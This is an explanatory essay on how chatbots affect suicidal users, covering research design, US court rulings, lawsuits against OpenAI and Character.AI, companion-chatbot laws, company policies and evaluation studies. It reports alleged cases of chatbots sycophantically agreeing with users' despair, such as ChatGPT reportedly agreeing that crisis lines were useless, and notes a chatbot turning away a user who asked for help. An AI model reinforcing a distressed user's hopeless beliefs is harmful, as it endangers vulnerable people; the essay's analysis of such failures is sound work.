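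All these reports come from people who survived, so the surveys miss anyone who died after a chatbot failed them. The lawsuits have the opposite gap, because people whom a chatbot helped through the night don't appear in them. Survivors also can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, since the urge might have passed anyway or they might have woken a relative for help.

### What a comparison group would add

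Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot regularly, and ten in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year without it. That makes 10,000 deaths, and many of those people would probably have told the chatbot about their distress. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 500 more or 500 fewer deaths. Newspapers could publish the same 36 cases either way, because prevented deaths don't get reported.

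Surveys have a similar problem, because distressed people seek out chatbots. Nagata and colleagues describe a study published in 2024 that followed Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health, as we would expect if distress leads to heavy use and not the other way around. However, the study looked at common symptoms across a whole group, so it could have missed serious harm to a few people, and we can't draw conclusions about suicide from it. Nagata and colleagues add that most research measures AI use and mental health at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

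A better study would enroll a large group of people, including many with suicidal ideation, before they start using a chatbot. It would measure their use from company logs instead of participants' memory, and their outcomes from hospital and death records. Even then, people who chose to use the chatbot heavily might differ from the rest in ways the records don't show.

Researchers could get around this by studying changes to the models, because users don't choose when a company releases an update. They could compare emergency visits for self-harm before and after a change like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025, and check whether visits rose more among people who were already heavy users than among light users. A rise only among heavy users would be hard to attribute to the season or the news. To separate the three mechanisms, researchers would also need to know what the replies contained and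 how much contact each user had with other people.

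## How the law separates publishing from encouraging

Courts can't wait for studies like these before deciding who is responsible for a death. Long before anyone sued a chatbot company, American judges had ruled on cases involving songs, magazine articles and text messages, and they treated publishers very differently from people who encouraged someone they knew. The publisher cases are the natural guide if a chatbot's influence is more like media exposure, while the cases about individuals are the natural guide if it is more like a relationship.

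These rulings concern legal responsibility, so they can't show how much any message affected anyone. A publisher can win in court and still have contributed to a death, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a great deal of harmful speech. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.*, Rubin (1987) wrote for a federal appeals court that this protection does not assume, naively, that "speech can do no harm". It reflects a judgment that the benefits of free speech outweigh the harm.

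### Songs, articles and broadcasts

In *Herceg*, a 14-year-old died after copying a practice described in a magazine article. The article had warned readers at least ten times that the practice was dangerous. A jury awarded his mother and the friend who found him a total of $182,000, on the theory that the article had incited him.

The appeals court reversed the verdict. Under the usual American test, speech counts as incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Rubin found that the article did not even advocate the practice. He also rejected carelessness as a basis for liability, because a publisher could then be liable for an article about hang-gliding. He quoted John Stuart Mill's example of the claim that corn dealers starve the poor. Mill held that a newspaper should be free to print the claim, but that a speaker might deserve punishment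 for delivering it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The same words appear in different situations in Mill's two cases, as they do in the article and the chatbot replies in the earlier example.

A year later, a California appeals court considered a suit over the death of a 19-year-old who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (Croskey, 1988), the family alleged a "special relationship" between the singer and his fans, partly because he addressed the listener as "you". That is close to what Horton and Wohl meant by a parasocial bond. The court upheld the suit's dismissal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Netflix Wins Lawsuit Over 13 Reasons Why, on Statute of Limitations Grounds* quotes the court's key statement that there was "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, and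 nothing a listener did could change them. A chatbot does interact with a particular user, so this part of the reasoning doesn't protect its developer.

The California court had to distinguish an older case, *Weirum v. RKO General*. A radio station had run a live contest with a prize for the first driver to reach its disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to win forced another driver off the road and killed him. In 1975, the state's supreme court held the station liable, although the station did not know who was listening and presumably wanted only to attract an audience. A speaker can therefore be liable for urging people on in real time, even without knowing who they are. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote the blog post, prefers to explain *Weirum* as a case about soliciting an illegal act, speeding. That explanation would be harder to apply to suicide, which is not a crime in most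 of the places these cases concern.

Volokh had also written a brief for free-speech groups supporting Netflix in the suit over *13 Reasons Why*. The family of a 15-year-old objected partly to the way Netflix promoted the series to viewers it expected to be interested. The brief compared this to a bookseller making suggestions to a regular customer. The appeals court never ruled on that comparison, because the parents had sued too late.

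### Messages to one person

In *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (Kafker, 2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Carter was 17 when her 18-year-old boyfriend, who had attempted suicide before, died by suicide. They rarely met and mostly kept in touch by text and phone. She first urged him to get professional help, but after he refused, she helped him plan his death and scolded him for delaying.

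The trial judge found that almost two weeks of this behavior was reckless but had not caused the death. He found that Carter caused it on the final evening, when the young man broke off his attempt and she told him by phone to resume it. She knew he was afraid, and she did not call for help afterward. Kafker emphasized that she was the young man's closest confidant, had constantly pressured him and knew his weaknesses. The ruling did not extend to general discussions of suicide, where prosecution would raise serious free-speech concerns.

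In *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* in 2014, Minnesota's supreme court distinguished encouraging a suicide from assisting one. Melchert-Dinkel had posed as a suicidal nurse on internet forums, won the trust of two strangers by pretending to care about them, and encouraged both to end their lives. Both died. State law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The court struck out "advise" and "encourage" because they covered too much protected speech, but kept "assist", which could include giving a specific person instructions.

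The trial court then convicted Melchert-Dinkel again, this time of assisting one suicide and attempting to assist the other. *Court affirms US man's conviction in assisted suicide* (2015) reports that an appeals court upheld the first conviction and reversed the second. The man who died had received instructions, but the woman had not followed Melchert-Dinkel's advice. According to Courthouse News, the appeals judge wrote that he had "merely encouraged" her and offered general comfort or support for her decision.

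Massachusetts therefore punished pressure from someone close, applied at a decisive moment, while Minnesota punished information that enabled the death and did not treat the false friendship as enough. The Minnesota rule resembles the narrow version of the media position, in which the worst thing a reply can contain is a method, except that a general book or article would remain legal. One Minnesota justice dissented because he thought speech alone should not count as assistance, and he worried that the court had endangered such books. The majority replied that the case concerned only words aimed at an individual.

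An organization can also break this law. A Minnesota jury convicted Final Exit Network, a national group, over advice it gave a woman who died in 2007. Courthouse News reports that jurors had to find that the group's conduct or words were directed at her and enabled her to take her life. The court fined the group $30,000. MPR News' *U.S. Supreme Court won't hear Minnesota assisted suicide case* (2017) reports that the Supreme Court let the conviction stand.

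Carter and Melchert-Dinkel had relationships with the people they encouraged, and they also wanted them to go through with suicide. The magazine and the record company had neither the relationship nor the intent. Intent can matter even for a publisher. In 1997, a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the motion that it had intended to help criminals. The older cases therefore don't show whether a close relationship is enough for responsibility when nobody intends harm, which can be the situation with a chatbot.

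### Applying the older cases to a chatbot

A chatbot's reply has a known recipient in the sense that matters in Minnesota, since the model writes it for one user. But the developer trained the model months earlier without any particular user in mind, much as Osbourne recorded his songs without any particular listener in mind. Whether the speech had a target depends on whether a court looks at the reply or the training.

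Direct address is easier to settle, because a chatbot's "you" refers to the person who has just written to it, whereas Osbourne's "you" referred to any listener. The user can also reply and get another answer, which makes the exchange more like Carter's messages than a song.

It is less clear whether chatbots persist as Carter did. She kept raising the subject and demanded promises. A typical chatbot waits for the user to write, and the failures described in the chat-log research usually involved agreement rather than pressure. Some chatbots do try to keep a conversation going, and months of agreement may be harmful, but a family relying on months of messages would face the causation problem from *Carter*, where even weeks of deliberate pressure did not count as the cause until the last call. The lower standard of proof in civil court would help the family, but they would still have to show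 that the chatbot made a difference.

Knowledge is harder to establish with a chatbot. Carter knew about her boyfriend's earlier attempts because he had told her. A user may tell a chatbot just as much, but perhaps no employee ever reads the transcript. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that Kristie Carrier alleges her daughter disclosed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT more than a dozen times without OpenAI's systems flagging the conversations for human review. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has argued, in a case over a mass shooting, that it could not have known what the user planned.

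If courts counted only what employees actually knew, a company would have a reason not to look for signs of danger. A rule based on what the company should have known would remove much of that incentive. Massachusetts already allows recklessness to be shown by what the defendant knew or by what a reasonable person would have known. For a chatbot, the second test might depend on whether a competent detection system would have identified the danger.

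Intent is the biggest obstacle. Minnesota's law covers only intentional assistance, and the California court in *McCollum* required that the defendant specifically intend the suicide. A language model has no intent that courts recognize, and a company that trains its chatbot to recommend crisis lines plainly doesn't want users to die. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented developers from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't establish that the developer intended the harm.

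### Treating the chatbot as a defective product

Product liability avoids most of these difficulties. A family suing over a faulty heater has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. They don't have to show that the manufacturer knew the victim or wished them harm. In California, a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

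*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of this theory against a chatbot. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Character Technologies relied on the publisher cases. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

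Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed in May 2025. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

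Critics objected mainly to how the judge handled speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organization FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls it odd that the company could invoke its listeners' rights while its own role as a speaker remained unclear. These complaints are reasonable, but the ruling was preliminary. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and she left the speech question open. No higher court answered it, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

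Design is also hard to separate from expression. Suppose a chatbot tells the person in the earlier example that their family would be better off without them. The company can call that sentence expression, and the family can call it the result of a design that rewarded agreement and of safeguards that weakened in long conversations, and both would be right. The family can identify some alleged defects, such as the lack of an age check, without reading the chatbot's replies, but they still have to explain how the defect led to harm, which will normally involve what the chatbot wrote.

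Treating the chatbot as a product therefore only postpones the choice between publisher and companion. A court can call it a product without deciding what else it is, but a jury deciding whether the defect caused the death has to consider whether information, attachment or repeated agreement harmed the user. Of the three positions, the feedback position fits the product theory best because it already puts the blame on design.

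### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing their son's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages look like a strong defense if a chatbot is like a magazine, but they matter less than the rest of what it told him if it is more like a confidant.

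Carrier's suit, filed in June 2026, draws on both comparisons. She alleges that ChatGPT acted as her daughter's confidant and best friend, and that it moved from recommending crisis lines to agreeing that they were no help. But besides damages, she wants a court to make OpenAI display warnings and automatically end conversations about self-harm, which are closer to content rules. Ending the conversation could leave a person in crisis feeling abandoned, as Saltz and Leibowicz warned, especially someone who saw the chatbot as a friend. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version involved was no longer available.

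Carrier's lawyers counted 18 similar suits in the coordinated California proceeding at that time. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more on October 16, 2026 and expected them to join that proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis brought the other two. The claims, all still unproven, include product liability and negligence as well as manslaughter and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, so the lawyers are treating ChatGPT both as a product and as comparable to a person. The 15-year-old reportedly had no history of mental health problems. That may make it harder to argue that OpenAI knew he was vulnerable, but a product claim doesn't depend on that knowledge.

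Other plaintiffs have compared chatbots to professionals. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it advised their daughter about her medication. If a court applied that idea to emotional support, a developer might owe users something like a therapist's duty of care, even users who felt no attachment to the chatbot.

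### Laws about relationships and laws about content

Legislators can set duties before anyone is harmed, and several have written laws specifically for chatbots that people treat as companions. The table compares three of these laws with a British law that regulates content.

| Law | Date | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force November 5, 2025 | AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person |
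| California's SB 243 | In force January 1, 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent suicidal content, with crisis referrals; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Published December 2025 | AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally | Have a human take over when a user explicitly threatens suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact; remind users to pause after two hours |
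| Britain's Online Safety Act | Child-safety duties in force July 25, 2025 | Mainly services where users share or search for content | Protect children from content that encourages suicide or gives instructions |

New York and California use the chatbot's relationship with the user to decide which products to regulate, but most of the duties they impose are of a kind that could apply to a magazine. A company has to label the chatbot as a machine, provide a crisis line and, in California, keep certain content out. Reminders that the chatbot is software rest on the assumption that people are less affected when they remember this. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. A reminder might still interrupt a long session, and the interruption could matter more than the message.

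The Chinese draft went further by requiring a company to do some of what a worried friend would do. It also barred developers from making psychological dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, which addresses displacement directly. The first requirement reduces privacy, however, and people who turn to a chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else may say less if they expect it to alert their family.

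Britain's law has the opposite gap. Lawmakers wrote it with social media and search engines in mind, so as passed in 2023 it left out some chatbots that only talk privately to one user. The American definitions raise a different boundary problem, because a general assistant may become a companion for only some of its users. Most of the recent suits concern ChatGPT, which many people use mainly for practical tasks.

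The two states also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while in California an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued, but they won't have to report whether the users contacted anyone.

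## What each view asks of a model's behaviour

New York and California require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but don't specify the rest of the reply. Each of the three positions suggests rules for that part. Under all three, a chatbot must never explain a suicide method or agree that someone should die. They differ more over what it should do next, especially when the user doesn't want the help it has offered.

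### Rules about content

On the media position, a developer should apply the guidelines for journalists to every reply. The chatbot would leave out details of methods, never present suicide as a solution, and include some hope and a source of help. It would do this for all users, because a developer often can't tell which of them are at risk, and in fiction too, because a detail about a method is just as informative in a short story as in a factual answer.

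One such rule, in Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, is that Gemini should not produce instructions for suicide or self-harm, including eating disorders. Meta offers a similar rule as software. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, its Llama Guard model labels text about suicide and self-harm so that outside developers can block replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Content rules are easy to turn into software because a second program can check a reply without knowing anything about the person who will read it.

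Hope is harder to check for, since a chatbot can express it in a way that nobody in despair would believe. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its written rules for how its models should behave, warns against unrealistic reassurance. One of its examples of a bad reply is a cheerful speech about everything worth living for. Other people's experience may be more convincing. For *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside suggests that chatbots share real accounts of how people survived such thoughts. The trials of recovery stories tested something similar, but a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, could choose an account that resembled the user's situation.

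A developer can satisfy most content rules by having the chatbot give a helpline number and say nothing else. Someone who has just confided in the chatbot may take that as a rejection, which is the abandonment that Saltz and Leibowicz warned about. The guidelines don't call for such a bare reply, and a chatbot can withhold one piece of information and still talk about the pain that led to the question. But developers still have an incentive to give only the number, because it is unlikely to do harm that anyone can trace to the reply's wording, whereas each further sentence might.

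Applying the rules to fiction also has a drawback. A chatbot that refused any story involving suicide would be useless to a novelist writing about a family bereaved by it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, takes a milder approach in its suicide and self-harm protocol. It tries to prevent content that promotes or facilitates suicide, and it shows a banner with crisis services when a conversation centers on fictional suicide or when the user wants to help someone else. A user whose story is really about themselves may need the banner, and a novelist can ignore it. But users may stop noticing it if it appears too often.

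### Rules modeled on people who help

On the relationship view, a chatbot should act more like someone trained to respond to a suicidal person. One model is gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to do this. In a common form called Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), the gatekeeper asks directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and then refers them to a suitable service. A chatbot that shows a helpline as soon as it detects a worrying phrase skips the first two steps, so it makes the referral without assessing how serious the danger is or giving the person a reason to call.

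Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could act as gatekeepers. The role is appealing partly because it is modest, since a gatekeeper only has to get people to someone who can treat them. But persuading users to seek help goes further than OpenAI's own wording, which says the model should gently encourage them to consider seeking more support. Pressing harder might lead more people to seek help, or it might make them close the app, and then the chatbot can't reach them. Whiteside would have the chatbot become more directive about contacting another person as the user's distress rises.

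A safety plan is for the hours and days after the conversation. The person and a helper write it together, listing the warning signs of a crisis, ways to cope, people to turn to, emergency contacts and how to put the means of suicide out of easy reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. Whiteside describes how a crisis narrows people's thinking until they can hardly solve problems or remember getting through earlier crises, so a plan written beforehand can spare them some of that thinking.

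A chatbot could help someone write a plan and suggest keeping a copy elsewhere. The plan should name people, because listing the chatbot as the first place to turn would defeat much of the plan's purpose. The step about limiting access to means conflicts with the content rules, since a clinician may need to discuss a particular method to put it out of reach. As a compromise, the chatbot could suggest asking a trusted person to look after anything the user is worried about having nearby, without naming or comparing methods.

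The third practice is the warm handoff from one helper to the next. Participants in the workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz describe saw this as a largely unsolved design problem for chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a partial answer. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated systems later detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short request to check in, which doesn't include what the user wrote.

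The user therefore keeps some privacy and has a chance to speak first. But an hour can be a long time in a crisis, and a notification does less to connect the user with someone than an introduction would. The feature also depends on users choosing someone in advance, and people who believe they are a burden may be especially reluctant to ask.

Other rules concern the chatbot's own place in the user's life. It should take an interest in the user's friends and relatives, never suggest that it understands the user in a way nobody else does, and be honest about its limits. Whiteside wants chatbots to repeat that they are machines whenever suicidal thoughts come up. This can sound dismissive, and the *Model Spec* treats it as a violation for the model merely to say that it isn't a therapist and give a helpline. The reminder may work better if it leads to an offer of help, for example if the chatbot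 says that it can't be there in person tonight and asks who could.

The *Model Spec* bars any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. OpenAI gives this rule and the ban on encouraging self-harm "root" authority, the highest level. The instruction to be supportive and keep the conversation going has only "user" authority, so developers and users can customize it. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model could therefore have more freedom to make the chatbot end conversations early than to make it possessive.

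Even if a chatbot follows all these rules well, the user may come to prefer talking to it over talking to people. Suggesting that they call a friend and limiting the chatbot's warmth each address only part of this problem. In the British trial, warmer models made people more attached without improving their emotional health, so limiting warmth may have little downside. But the trial did not focus on people in crisis, for whom feeling heard for one evening could matter more than their average emotional health over a month.

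### Rules against strengthening a belief

On the feedback position, the chatbot's main task is to avoid making despair or a delusion more convincing. It can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the belief that comes with it. If someone says their family would be better off without them, they are clearly in pain, but the chatbot has no good evidence that this is true. It should gently say so, ask why they think it, and avoid adding reasons to believe it.

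OpenAI and Google have published rules like this. The *Model Spec* tells models to affirm the user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Google has trained Gemini to avoid reinforcing false beliefs and to distinguish gently between subjective experience and objective fact.

The chat-log research suggests two further rules. Since the chatbots' earlier delusional messages strongly influenced their later ones, a chatbot should be ready to take back something it said and admit it was wrong. It should also consider where a conversation is heading, because a series of reasonable replies can still lead to a bleak conclusion. After sympathizing with a user about several people who haven't called, it might ask about someone who has.

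Some families are cruel, so a chatbot may be mistaken when it insists that a user's relatives mean well, and it will then lose the trust of a user who knows better. It can accept that relatives have behaved badly without accepting that the user's death would make anything better.

Too much disagreement can also drive people away. Anthropic gave its late-2025 models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and checked whether they changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company had trained to push back more, changed course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had reduced the pushback in Opus because users could find it excessive, and it describes the results as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. A chatbot talking with someone in distress may need to choose when to disagree. It could let a complaint about an impatient friend pass,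 but question the person's conclusion that nobody cares.

### A user who turns down a crisis line

Suppose the person in the earlier example tells a chatbot that they sometimes wish they were dead and that their family would manage better without them. They don't mention a plan, so this appears to be passive ideation. The chatbot responds kindly and gives them a crisis line number. The person says they don't want to call.

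On the media position, this changes little, because the next reply still has to be safe for anyone to read. The chatbot would say that thoughts like these can ease, perhaps mention someone who came through a similar time, and offer one or two other kinds of help, such as a text service or a doctor. It would not agree with what the person said about their family. It could write this reply without knowing why they didn't want to call.

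On the relationship view, the chatbot would first ask directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves and whether they might act on it soon, because a vague wish to be dead can hide a more urgent risk. It would then ask why they don't want to use the crisis line.

They may dislike talking on the phone, in which case they could text. They may be afraid of being forced into a hospital, which Saltz and Leibowicz give as a reason some people avoid helplines. The chatbot can't honestly promise that this won't happen, since crisis lines sometimes call emergency services when they think someone is in imminent danger. It can say so and help the person think of someone else to contact. Or they may feel that the line is for people with worse problems, and the chatbot can gently point out that this is the belief about being a burden again. If they still don't want to call, it could offer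 to help them write a message to their sister.

On the feedback position, the chatbot should not treat the person's doubts as facts. It can respect their decision not to call a crisis line without agreeing that crisis lines are useless. Kristie Carrier's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT came to agree with her daughter that they were. The chatbot should also explain that it knows the family only through what the person has written, and ask about something that might not fit that account, such as the last time their sister got in touch.

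Most of these suggestions are compatible, but someone who is exhausted won't read eight paragraphs or answer five questions, so the chatbot has to decide what to say first. It should probably ask about immediate danger first, because the answer affects everything else. If the person might act tonight, Whiteside suggests focusing on the next ten minutes, connecting them with 988 and offering calming steps while they are on the line. If they say they wouldn't act on these thoughts, the chatbot has time to ask about the crisis line, and can wait to question the belief about the family until the person feels listened to.

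### Where the rules conflict

The two positions conflict most over whether a chatbot should end the conversation. The media position gives a reason to end it, because a chatbot that stops talking can't write anything harmful, though the guidelines don't require this. On the relationship position, ending it could be the most harmful thing the chatbot does. OpenAI's rule is that the model "should never change or quit the conversation". By contrast, Particle News, a site that summarizes other news reports, lists stopping at the first sign of self-harm among Character.AI's safeguards. Google seems to have moved toward staying. Its policy in February 2026 was to redirect the user without continuing, but in April Jones Bell and Richardson announced that a link to crisis services would remain visible for the rest of the conversation.

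The feedback position gives a better reason to end some conversations, because a transcript full of despair or delusion shapes what the model writes next. But a developer could discard the transcript without abandoning the user. The chatbot could explain that it was starting over, keep a short note about the risk, and continue talking.

Google's link also eases the conflict between uniform and tailored replies. Everyone sees the same link, so the reply beside it can respond to the individual without repeating a phone number. Tailoring still depends on detecting who is at risk, and detectors make mistakes, so it makes sense to apply the prohibitions to everyone and tailor the help. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 protections when the company isn't confident of a user's age.

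The positions also differ on warmth. On the media position, a kind tone matters little as long as the content is safe. On the relationship position, the user has to feel heard. On the feedback position, the danger is that a warmer model will also agree with the user more, as happened when Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer. The *Model Spec* usefully distinguishes attention from affection. The model may offer to listen to a lonely user, but it shouldn't tell them how special they are or how happy they make it.

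Google's protections for minors also bar Gemini from expressing needs. This could remove a benefit, since feeling needed may protect people from suicide. But that protection could disappear when the user realizes the chatbot is only pretending to need them.

Finally, the chatbot has to decide whether to bring the subject up again. A friend who heard about suicidal thoughts on Monday would probably ask about them on Wednesday. Whiteside and other suicide prevention experts have urged developers to learn from Caring Contacts, a practice of sending people brief, supportive messages after a crisis. The media position gives no particular reason to follow up, and on the feedback position, following up could start the same hopeless conversation again.

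A good follow-up might therefore ask about the next step, such as whether the user managed to text their sister, rather than the user's distress. The chatbot could ask in advance whether the user wants it to check in, partly because someone else might see the screen. OpenAI's temporary notes on earlier warning signs are a more cautious option, though the user may not realize what ChatGPT remembers.

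### What companies have published

The table shows which position each of the main published rules fits best. The companies don't classify them this way.

| Rule | Company | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| Give no instructions for suicide or self-harm | Google, OpenAI | Media |
| Show crisis services, including in conversations about fictional suicide | Anthropic | Media |
| Encourage users to connect with people they trust | Anthropic, OpenAI | Relationship |
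| Don't change the subject or quit the conversation | OpenAI | Relationship |
| Don't act as a companion or simulate intimacy with minors | Google | Relationship |
| Acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false beliefs | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Feedback |
| Allow no open-ended chat for under-18s | Character.AI | Relationship or feedback |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have rules that go beyond content, so in practice none of them treats a reply purely as media. But their models may not follow these rules. OpenAI's principles for teenagers include putting safety first and encouraging offline relationships. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) reports that in August the company launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats. In October, the nonprofit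 Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it failed in five key areas of the group's tests.

Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that Character.AI would take the more drastic step of ending open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected about 10% of the platform's 20 million users to leave as a result. The company's explanation, which SiliconANGLE quotes, was that regulators and news reports had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter. They had also raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which no content rule could address.

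Teenagers could still use other features. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one in which they pick two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then make choices in a guided adventure. The company had replaced something like a relationship with something closer to interactive television.

A ban can cut teenagers off from a character they confide in, and some may move to a less careful chatbot. On the relationship view, a chatbot should therefore take care in how it says goodbye. Character.AI gave teenage users about four weeks' notice and a daily limit that started at two hours and then fell. This gave them time to adjust, but a careful ending would also help them find someone else to talk to.

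The company's later troubles raised the separate question of what would happen to everything its users had confided. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on the company's collapse in October 2026. The same month, a coalition of 40 attorneys general called for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). By late November, state attorneys general were trying to stop an auction of users' chat histories. *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI* (Bell, 2026) reports officials' warning that the sale would include explicit conversations with children.

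Therapists have a duty to keep what patients tell them confidential. A developer that invites people to confide in a chatbot could make a similar commitment by storing only what helps the user, letting users delete it, and promising not to sell it if the company fails. Without that promise, the details that let a chatbot ask about someone's sister can be sold in bankruptcy, and people who learn this may be less willing to confide in anyone the next time they are in crisis.

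## How each view would test a model

A developer that adopts any of these rules also has to check whether its model follows them. On the media position, a tester can send the model a message and compare the reply with a checklist, because everything that matters is in the text. On the relationship position, the tester has to score whole conversations, because a model that replies well to the first message may reply badly to the fifth. The tester also eventually has to find out what happened to the users. On the feedback position, the tester would also track whether the user and the model became more certain of something as the conversation went on. Saltz and Leibowicz list how to measure safety over time as one of the points the industry has not agreed on.

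### Checking replies against a list

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist to compare 25 popular chatbots. One researcher played a teenager in three emergencies, including suicidal thoughts, and sent each chatbot the same prepared messages. Two pediatricians read the short transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from. They marked whether the chatbot had recognized that the teenager needed care and whether it had suggested a specific service.

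General assistants recognized the need for care in 90% of conversations, and companion chatbots in 40%. General assistants suggested a specific service in 73% of conversations, and companion chatbots in 11%. Each chatbot had only one conversation per emergency, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A checklist can identify products that lack basic safeguards with little effort.

The result can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Someone who uses ChatGPT goes through OpenAI's app, which may add hidden instructions and filters. Other companies can build their own products by sending text straight to the model through a developer interface, or API. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times by each route.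 Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question.

The models gave direct answers to 77.4% of the questions through the developer interface and 62.2% in the apps. For the questions clinicians considered most dangerous, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%. Gemini was an exception, answering directly slightly more often in its app. A company that builds a homework helper or a video game character on one of these models may therefore get a less careful chatbot than the public app, unless it adds its own protections.

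An earlier study had put the same 30 questions to three chatbots. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), all three declined to answer the most dangerous questions but did not clearly distinguish between low, medium and high risk.

Counting direct answers is a crude way to measure safety, as Cantor and colleagues acknowledge. One of the 30 messages asked for advice about the sender's own suicidal thoughts. xAI's chatbot Grok answered it directly every time through the developer interface and never in its app. If a tester counted every direct answer as a failure, the app would look safer than the developer interface, even though it turned away or redirected a user who had asked for help.

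### What chatbots do when the user says no

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond after a user declines a referral, which most checklists don't cover. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. The user began by disclosing passive suicidal ideation, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. This continued until a reply contained no referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

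Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Almost all of these first referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of the first replies also asked about the user's safety. If the 17 chatbots had been scored only on whether they gave a referral, they would have been almost impossible to tell apart.

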